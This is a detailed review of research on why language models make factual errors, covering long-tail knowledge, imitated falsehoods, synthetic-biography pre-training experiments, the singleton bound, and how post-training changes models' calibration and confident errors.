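*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers used software to search 2.1 terabytes of text, including the pre-training text of two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

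A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. A count of matching documents is therefore about three times the number that state the fact.

Another possible explanation is that questions about rare facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when given the right Wikipedia paragraph. These results show only that the questions weren't harder to read, and the facts could still be harder to memorize.

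They therefore also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many matching documents in the full corpus, and hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same share, so the second model was somewhat worse in general. The comparison covers only questions whose documents had been deleted, so it can't show how much of the fall came from this general decline. It is still good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, although experiments that vary repetition directly are a cleaner test.

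In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a measure that is easier to collect, how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Their test set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, it answered 19% correctly, while GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16%.

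Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer a person's nationality from their name, and one that answers "red" to questions about color will sometimes be right. Popularity mattered little for questions about countries, where accuracy was high throughout. It mattered more for questions about authors and directors, whom a model can't easily guess. Page views are also a rough proxy for how often the rarest facts appear in text. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of times a subject's name appeared no longer predicted accuracy when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

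The two studies disagree about whether larger models help with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but so slowly that matching people would take an enormous model. They give the size as one quadrillion parameters in one place (about 5,700 times the largest BLOOM model) and more than a quintillion in another (about 5.7 million times).

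Both estimates assume that developers keep training models as they did in 2022. Calderon and colleagues' test of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed that the threshold has since changed a lot for facts that Wikipedia covers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rarer knowledge as persistent.

Both studies scored only whether answers were correct, so they show where errors are common but not what probability the model assigned to each wrong answer.

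### Models whose training text is public

Few developers publish their pre-training text, so researchers often count mentions of a subject in a public corpus and hope that the corpus resembles the text the model was trained on. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects. It relied on a public corpus and presents its findings on exposure only as associations. Researchers can count directly in the OLMo models' training text because the Allen Institute for AI publishes it.

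*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appear in Dolma, an open corpus, with answers from ten copies of a model saved during pre-training. By about 30,000 training steps, the model was already more likely to recall frequent facts than rare ones, and the difference grew as training continued. The correlation held across 12 languages, but in many of them the model also recalled facts that rarely appeared in that language. The paper attributes this mainly to transfer between languages, so a count in one language can understate a model's exposure to a fact. Frequent facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, and the growing correlation doesn't rule that out.

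In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty by asking about each fact in two directions. For example, they asked whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. They did the same for marriages, twinned towns and shared borders, and counted how often each name appears in Dolma. OLMo 2 chat models were more likely to recognize a fact when the frequent name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference.

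The two questions ask about the same fact, so its difficulty can't explain the result. But the test included only true statements, so a model that was more inclined to say "yes" to questions about famous people would produce the same pattern without remembering anything more about them. Adding false statements, with invented siblings for Diego and for Raul, would show whether the pattern comes from memory or from a tendency to say "yes".

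Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to the setting of the singleton bound in *LUMOS*. They searched OLMo 2's training text for names that appear exactly once, and used another model to write multiple-choice questions from the passages containing those names. They report that, for rare facts, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations reached 84%, while the model's own answers reached 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. The two percentages come from different tasks, so the difference doesn't directly measure how many facts the models stored but failed to use.

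They also compared questions based on the training text with questions about events after March 2025. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 80–83% of the first group correctly and 44% of the second. To exclude questions that a model could answer from older knowledge, Ye and colleagues dropped every recent question that any of three models answered correctly in any of 11 open-ended attempts. This filtering exaggerates the contrast, and they acknowledge that it biases the set towards questions the models fail.

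The models then judged whether their own answers were correct. The largest model judged correctly on 80–84% of the questions from its training text but only 53–55% of the recent ones. It would have scored 80–83% on the training-text questions by approving every answer, because that many of its answers were correct. The smallest model seemed to reject nearly every answer. It judged correctly on 28–34% of the training-text questions and would have scored 24–30% by rejecting every answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that models judge themselves reliably on content they have trained on, but these results are weak evidence that either model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

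### Imitated falsehoods

More text about a subject doesn't help if the text is wrong, because models also copy popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such errors imitative falsehoods and presents 817 questions written to provoke them, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model tested was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, prompted to answer truthfully. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

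Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-Neo model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which rewards models for predicting human text. Larger models predict that text better, including the superstitions in it.

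The scoring rule could produce a similar trend. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided a false statement, so "No comment" passed, and small models could do well by saying little. The best GPT-3 setup gave answers that were both true and informative on only 21% of the questions. But larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed true and false answers.

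The choice of questions could also explain why larger models scored lower. Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered that model's score. However, GPT-Neo's larger models also did worse than its smaller ones, though the researchers didn't filter the questions against GPT-Neo. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation, but the researchers inferred that the falsehoods were common in the training text from the pattern of answers, without counting them.

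The decline with size appeared in models that had little or no post-training as chatbots. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size. In results they added later, newer systems, including InstructGPT, did better but still far worse than the person.

A high score today would be harder to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have trained on them. It could then give the reference answer about mirrors and still repeat a superstition that the test leaves out. A score can also rise because a model declines to answer more questions. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of the reference answers in a sample, so small differences between high scores mean little.

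### Probable wording on tasks with a fixed answer

Text frequency can also affect tasks that involve no facts about the world. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) gave language models tasks such as forming acronyms and decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. The models were more accurate when the correct output was probable as text, even though the procedure is the same whether the output is probable or not.

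Suppose, for example, that a model has decoded "She walked the" and the next coded word is "pbt", which stands for "cog". In the model's imperfect computation, the letters favor "cog" over "dog" by 50 to 1. If "dog" is 1,000 times as likely as "cog" after those words, and the model multiplies the two kinds of evidence, it will favor "dog" by 20 to 1. If the coded word were "qbt", which stands for "dog", and the letters favored "dog" by the same 50 to 1, the model would favor the right answer by 50,000 to 1.

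The models in these tests included chat models such as GPT-4, and their accuracy on a fixed procedure still depended on how probable the message's wording was. McCoy and colleagues later found the same dependence in OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, although o1 was more accurate overall. These results suggest that post-training, including training on reasoning, does not fully replace the preference for probable text.

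Supervised fine-tuning also trains next-token prediction, mostly on ordinary sentences, so the cipher results don't show that the habit of favoring common text comes from pre-training alone. Testing a base model and its chat version on the same ciphers would show whether post-training weakens or strengthens the habit. McCoy and colleagues also find it remarkable that systems that predict the next word statistically can decode rot-13 at all.

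### When an association conflicts with the question

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in July 2026, tested whether familiar associations can override a condition stated in the question. One question describes a theoretical physicist who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asks whether this is Edward Witten or Albert Einstein. The researchers took 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and paired those with the most similar profiles. Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists in a pair and added one fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. Models from four families answered them without web search.

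In the study's theory, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often each association occurred in pre-training. The main theorem assumes that the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. Under that assumption, a model would ignore the deciding fact and answer wrongly whenever the wrong association was more frequent. An extension allows the question to raise or lower each weight by a factor of up to $B$. The wrong association is then certain to outweigh the right one only if it is more than $B^2$ times as frequent, which means more than 100 times when $B = 10$.

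Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, so the models usually answered according to the deciding fact. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the other two erred on at most 3.4% of the questions. The models could compare the profiles well enough but had difficulty retrieving and using the facts from memory.

The researchers also tested whether models are simply more likely to give famous names, measuring fame with a score based on Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. The table shows each model's results with little or no reasoning before the answer. Confidence is the average figure the model reported, out of 100.

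| Model | Errors overall | Errors when the wrong scientist was not the more famous | Errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 97 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 15.4% | 9.5% | 91 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 34.2% | 17.4% | 72 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 41.3% | 34.7% | 85 | 85 |

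Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a preference for frequent names would have produced more. The document counts suggest that this is because models learn more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize. When a model had learned only one of the two relevant facts, it made more errors if the missing fact was the one that ruled out the wrong scientist.

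*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* instead proposes that the errors come from associations between a person and a particular award, post or university. That fits the results, but the researchers couldn't count those associations because the developers' training text isn't public. Models also made errors when they could state both relevant facts separately, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

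The second part of the study tests models on 500 everyday choices. In the motivating example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The tempting answers came from a database of people's word associations, again as a stand-in for frequency in text. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, so these rates don't indicate how often models make such errors in ordinary use. Gemini's low error rate on the questions about scientists also calls for caution, because Gemini wrote those questions.

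## Experiments that control the pre-training text

Rare facts differ from common ones in more ways than frequency, and researchers seldom know how often a particular fact appeared in a model's training text. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), that number is hard to estimate even with access to all the text. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing facts. They make up people, write sentences about them and train a model on those sentences, so they know how often each fact appears and in what words. They can also change the number of repetitions while keeping everything else the same.

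### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six details: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and the employer's city. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing among about 50 wordings for each sentence. The researchers trained models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning showed the models how to answer questions, but they could learn the answers about the second half only from the biographies.

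When each person had one biography, the model memorized the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time during pre-training. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, with 33% correct. A model with 682 million parameters still failed even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

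To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the details from the model's internal state at various points in a biography. For the employer, accuracy was about 2% until the words just before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to the details before it, roughly "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", rather than to the person. A question gives the person's name without those details, so the model lacks the text it needs to predict the employer.

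Varying the text fixed this. Accuracy rose to 41% when each person had five biographies in different words but the same order, to 70% when the same six sentences appeared in five different orders, and to 96.6% when both the words and the order varied. With both varied, the classifiers could predict nearly every detail right after the name. Adding the questions and answers about half the people to the pre-training text also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half even with one biography per person.

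Counts of matching documents, like those of Kandpal and colleagues, therefore don't capture how varied the documents are, though a few independent accounts of a fact can help a model recall it more than a thousand copies of one page. The result also suggests one reason why models couldn't recall some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found they had stored. The fine-tuning answers always named a detail, so a model that couldn't retrieve the right one would presumably name a wrong one. Allen-Zhu and Li measured only accuracy, so it isn't clear how much probability the model gave to its wrong answers.

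### When false answers about strangers appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track what a model learns during training. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and trained on 64,000 people, with about 32 biographies each. Every biography had a new combination of wordings in a new order, and the tests used wordings that the model hadn't seen for that person. The researchers measured the cross-entropy loss on the details alone and compared it with the loss of an ideal model that predicts each detail only from how common it is, without information about any individual. For a degree subject drawn evenly from a list of 100, that baseline is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

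The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each detail was, which quickly brought it to the baseline. Its performance then stayed there, sometimes for much of the training run, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model started to learn which person had which detail only after the plateau.

During the plateau, the model's attention, the component that determines which earlier tokens feed into each prediction, gradually shifts towards the person's name. To test whether this shift matters, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model from scratch using the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns from a model very early in training made learning slower than patterns from an untrained model did, probably because early in training attention goes to words such as "was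 born in" and away from the name.

During the plateau, the model knew nothing specific about any individual, so it gave each possible detail a probability close to its overall frequency. Its answers were mostly false but had low probabilities. To see how long this lasted, the researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people in its training text, its loss on these unseen people rose above the baseline because it was giving particular wrong details more probability than their overall frequency justified.

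Even before any post-training, the model makes a confident error, in the sense that it gives a wrong answer high probability. The singleton bound doesn't predict this, because a calibrated model could spread its probability over many answers for every person it hadn't trained on. The model was still less confident about these people than about those it had trained on, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers to distrust.

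The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Every training biography described one of the same 64,000 people, so names outside this group never appeared and the loss never penalized overconfidence about them. Ordinary pre-training text keeps introducing new names. However, Zucchet and colleagues found little difference when they gradually enlarged the population during training, which suggests that the fixed set of people isn't the whole explanation.

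They also varied how often people appeared. In a run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" were each eight times as likely to appear as anyone else. At the standard settings, that means about 89 biographies per celebrity and 11 for each of the others. The model was confident and correct about the celebrities but only about 50% accurate on the rest. The program assigned the details at random, so the rare facts were not inherently harder than the common ones, and the difference must come from frequency.

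Some imbalance still helps a model learn more overall, because a few people who appear often in the training text shorten the plateau. The researchers therefore trained on a small group first and added everyone else later. With 128,000 people, the best such schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 of them learned that group almost perfectly, but its accuracy across all 128,000 was 63.3%.

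### Gains and losses in a real pre-training run

Small models trained only on biographies may not learn as large ones do. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that put invented facts into ordinary pre-training. The team resumed training partly trained OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the original data, but replaced a small part of it with invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words and some ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances. After each step, they measured the probability that the model gave to phrases from the passages.

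Each appearance immediately raised the probability, which then fell as training continued on other text. The remaining share of the gain shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one. Versions of a model saved late in training gained no more than versions saved early.

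Chang and colleagues inferred a "learnability threshold" from how quickly models forget. If a fact reappears before the previous gain has faded, the gains add up until the model can state the fact. The model never learns a fact that reappears too rarely, however long training lasts. They reached this hypothesis by extending fitted lines beyond the training steps they measured. It would explain why models do poorly on rare facts in observational studies. It would also mean that models forget many singleton facts, which would add to the errors that the singleton bound guarantees.

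Later experiments gave similar results with tighter control. Zucchet and colleagues saw even faster forgetting when they switched their small models to new people, and attributed this to the more abrupt change of text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested competing facts using 50 pairs of fictional people, with 40 training sentences per person. It varied the share of sentences that linked each person to one fact or another, at five levels from none to all, restarting from the same model each time. The share changed which person the model was later more likely to give as the answer. The scientist questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* only suggested that associations have this effect, because nobody could count them. The new experiment shows that associations can change a model's answers, but it continued the training of finished models and doesn't show how often this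 causes errors in ordinary use.

### A test of the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, directly varied the share of singleton facts. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The facts were entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model errs when it joins the first half of one true entry to the second half of another. Bigram models are a crude imitation of a language model, but the researchers could train thousands of them and knew the true frequency of every fact. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reuses the set-up for that reason.

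Miao and Kearns set the singleton share by copying each entry a random number of times and then drawing 10,000 training entries from the resulting collection. They took the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very frequent and most are rare. Changing one parameter moves the singleton share from near zero to near 100%. Each trained model then wrote 10,000 entries, and the researchers counted those that matched no true entry.

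The rate of false output rose almost linearly, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the simulations as confirming Kalai and Vempala's prediction. The simulations confirm its direction but match its size only loosely. When every fact is a singleton, the bound would require a perfectly calibrated model to produce almost only false output. A 50% rate is compatible with the bound only because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons. Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide because the numerical relationship varied a lot between kinds of models and data. They didn't check the inequality itself.

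They then tested the other half of the theory, that a less calibrated model can make fewer errors. For 312 of the 5,000 training entries, they counted each pair of neighbouring items one extra time, as though the model had seen those entries twice. This raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the false output. When they did the same for all the entries, both measures returned to their original values, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

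For the rest of the study, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older pre-trained models, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on samples from 10,000 invented biographies. The models again produced less false output when the singleton share was lower. In the main test, with a singleton share of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The smaller T5 model's false output fell by about 40% and its miscalibration rose. Its error rate on prompts for particular details stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, whereas without repetition it kept falling slowly.

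In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples at the end increased false output, while repeating them at the start cut it by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages did not reduce false output in any of the models. GPT-2 is more similar to today's chatbots because T5 has a separate network for processing the input, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what repetition would do for a chatbot.

The way the T5 model improved also limits where the result applies. Ten copies of 5% of the examples make up about a third of the text in the last stage of training. If the model then wrote about those people a third of the time and always correctly, its false output would fall by about a third even if it made as many errors as before about everyone else. Miao and Kearns describe a similar mechanism, in which probability shifts towards facts the model has learned well, and warn that a model might mention the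 repeated facts too often. This shift helps when the model chooses what to write about, but the prompted error rate suggests that it would help little when a user chooses the subject, for example by asking for the schoolteacher's birthday.

In these models, errors do trade off against calibration, in the direction that the theory allows. Miscalibration reduces errors only when the misplaced probability goes to true statements rather than false ones. In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the predictions about strangers were also miscalibrated, but they put extra probability on false details.

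### Changing what training rewards

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) changed the loss in *PretrainRL*, whereas all the experiments above kept the next-token loss and changed the text. They argue that frequent facts keep a model from learning rare ones. If "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand.

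The standard loss penalizes this shortcut very weakly. A model that ignores the brand has a loss of 6.9 on each sentence about Brand B, but its average loss over all the sentences is only about 0.008. A model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by learning almost anything else.

PretrainRL trains the model directly against wrong answers it is likely to give. For each type of question, the researchers collected the 20 answers the model produced most often, and paired the correct answer with five wrong ones from this list. They then combined two losses, direct preference optimisation on these pairs and the ordinary next-token loss on the correct statement. The table gives accuracy after training with each loss alone and with both, on Mallen and colleagues' PopQA questions and on a set of Wikidata facts.

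| Base model and questions | Before | Next-token loss only | Preference loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B, PopQA | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.7% | 37.4% | 33.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 24.0% | 31.5% | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B, Wikidata | 27.6% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 64.7% |

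Each method used the same amount of data, so the last column's advantage over the second suggests that the training objective matters as well as exposure. For the two Qwen models on PopQA, about two-thirds of the total gain came from next-token training alone. On Wikidata, the correct answer was among Qwen3-4B's 50 most probable answers about 79% of the time with or without the extra loss, but it came first more often with the extra loss.

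Liu and colleagues' results call for caution, partly because the researchers appear to have tested the models on the same questions they trained them on. The scores therefore measure how well a model memorizes the answers it was given, not whether it makes fewer errors on other questions. Oddly, Llama3-8B got worse on PopQA after ordinary training on the correct answers, which suggests that the shared settings didn't suit every method. The researchers recorded the average probability of correct answers but not of wrong ones, so they didn't directly measure whether probable falsehoods had become less probable. They report no noticeable decline in general ability, although Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

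The researchers started from finished base models, although the name suggests a change to pre-training. They argue that a base model is easier to correct than one that has gone through post-training. In their comparison, accuracy on PopQA rose by 24.6 points for the base version of Qwen3-4B and by 22.5 for the chat version. The two gains are similar, so the results are better evidence about which loss to use than about when to use it.

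*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality (2026)* reports a simpler experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained tiny networks from scratch, one with only 15,145 parameters, to separate random strings that counted as facts from strings that did not. The networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, as the paper's theory predicts for a network with limited memory. When the researchers gave the facts more weight in the loss, the share of false strings with high confidence rose sharply. Next-token training on true text is an extreme case of such weighting, because the text contains no examples marked as false.

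### Small models and tidy facts

The models trained from scratch by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Zucchet and colleagues had at most 682 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Some evidence suggests that size alone doesn't overturn the findings. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases with 400 million parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li report similar retrieval failures in follow-up work with a billion parameters and 20 million invented people. Neither result shows how large the effects would be in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

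The facts in these experiments are also unusually arbitrary. Except for the employer's city in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, no detail helps to predict another, so a model has to memorize each one. The singleton bound assumes facts like these, but a model can partly guess many real facts from others. It can then assign a high probability to a plausible but wrong guess. This kind of error can hardly occur when a program has drawn every detail at random.

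The biographies are just as narrow in format. Each covers the same few details, all true, and none includes a statement that a detail is unknown. A model trained on them therefore has no misconceptions to copy and no examples of abstention to learn from. The experiments can show how pre-training produces a false answer and how probable that answer becomes, but they can't show whether pre-training on text that includes "I don't know" would teach a model when to give that answer.

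## The same model before and after post-training

A base model and the chat model made from it have the same pre-training. If their errors differ, the cause must be post-training or the way researchers prompt the two models. Developers of open models often release both versions, so anyone can compare them. But this comparison tests all of post-training at once, so only experiments on single training methods can show which part is responsible.

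### OpenAI's plots for GPT-4

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its two plots use part of MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's probabilities matched these frequencies almost exactly, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After reinforcement learning from human preferences, the calibration error on the same questions rose about tenfold, to 0.074.

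The model's knowledge seems to have changed very little. OpenAI reported that the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections of exams before reinforcement learning and 74.0% after.

These plots are more than three years old, and they concern the choice of a single letter. Developers have published little to update them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence since 2023 therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models, which are usually small.

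### Confident errors in five pairs of models

The largest claim about post-training comes from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), which compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. About 12,500 came from PopQA, a set by Mallen and colleagues that includes many little-known subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. Each model gave its most probable answer, and a program checked it against a list of accepted names. The researchers measured an answer's probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. They called a wrong answer a high-confidence error if this mean was 0.95 or more.

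Base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, while their chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many. The table also includes the correct answers that passed the same threshold, to show how far a user could trust an answer above it.

| Model | Base: wrong answers among those at 0.95 or more | Wrong share | Chat: wrong answers among those at 0.95 or more | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 2,475 | 3.9% | 1,366 of 5,499 | 24.8% |
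| Qwen3-8B | 50 of 1,935 | 2.6% | 1,768 of 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 of 1,444 | 2.6% | 596 of 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 of 1,746 | 3.2% | 560 of 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 of 2,831 | 3.7% | 2,061 of 8,788 | 23.5% |

For Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors rose 14-fold for two reasons. The chat model gave 2.2 times as many answers above the threshold, and the share of those answers that were wrong rose 6.3-fold, from about one in 26 to one in four.

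The threshold is also stricter for the base model. Only 20% of its correct answers reached 0.95, compared with 45% of the chat model's. Accepting the same number of answers from each model and comparing the errors would be fairer, but Huang and colleagues don't do this. They do show that a stricter threshold would help the chat model only a little. When they dropped the least confident fifth of its answers above 0.95, 22% of the rest were still wrong.

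In a sample of 500 confident errors, about three-quarters of the answers named something closely related to the correct answer or better known than it. For example, Qwen3-8B gave France instead of Belgium as the country where the Battle of Waterloo took place, with an average token probability of 0.989, and named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. On PopQA, such errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The familiar associations behind these answers presumably come from pre-training, but the base models usually gave their wrong answers a lower probability.

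### How far the counts can be trusted

If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95, the model gave a three-token answer a total probability of about 86%, not 95%. For long answers, the mean is a very poor guide to the probability the model gave the fact in question. In a 40-token sentence, the mean would reach 0.95 even if the model gave the first token of the name a probability of only 13%, as long as all the other tokens were certain.

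Grading by string matching can also mark a correct answer as wrong, for example when the list lacks a nickname. To check for this, two annotators read 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be plainly false, so grading mistakes probably don't explain the increase. The annotators didn't check answers that the program had marked as correct, so the audit is weaker evidence of the models' overall accuracy.

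A bigger problem is that the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The table above uses its main comparison, but in its later test of prompt formats, Mistral-7B makes 63 confident errors before post-training and 1,630 after it. A breakdown by question set matches these counts, which raise the wrong share from 1.1% to 15.4%. Qwen3-8B has a 35-fold increase in the main comparison but a 10-fold increase in the prompt test, where Llama 3 8B has the 35-fold increase instead. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% with post-training in the main comparison, but the breakdown implies that it rises from 35.8% to 47.6%.

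Every version of the counts shows a large increase, so the evidence that there was an increase is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The models at the low and high ends of the "10 to 35 times" range differ from one table to another.

The study also measured answer probability, not stated confidence, and its prompts asked only for a name, which left the models no room to express doubt. In a separate test, the researchers told four chat models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3-8B then dropped or corrected 75% of its confident errors, nearly always by abstaining, but it also lost 35% of its confident correct answers. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B dropped or corrected only 8% and 5% of their errors. A chat model can therefore assign a very high probability to a false name in one prompt and decline to give that name in another.

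### Prompt format and training

Base and chat models normally receive different prompts, and Kim and Kang's experiments showed that a prompt can strongly change an answer's probability. Huang and colleagues gave the base models an instruction and two example questions with answers, such as who wrote *1984*. They gave the chat models the question in their usual chat format. To separate the effect of training from that of format, they also gave three chat models the question alone, without the markers between turns. The table shows the number of confident errors.

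| Model | Base model with two examples | Chat model in chat format | Chat model with bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, 51% of the additional errors remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. By this count, the paper's conclusion that training accounts for most of the increase holds only for Mistral-7B. Training looks more important when the effects are expressed as multiples. It multiplied Mistral-7B's errors by 13.7, and the format multiplied them by a further 1.9. For Llama 3 8B, the two factors were almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9.

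The bare prompt lacks the instruction and the two examples in the base model's prompt, although Huang and colleagues call the two prompts identical. The examples show a model what form the answer should take, so omitting them may have lowered the chat models' probabilities and hidden some of the effect of training.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense avoid this problem in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026). They tested six base models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and their chat versions on MMLU. They gave each base model and its chat version the same plain prompt, then tested the chat version again in its chat format. As in OpenAI's plots, confidence was the probability the model assigned to each option's letter.

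| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: chat model in chat format | Calibration error: base | Calibration error: chat model, plain prompt | Calibration error: chat model in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
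| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
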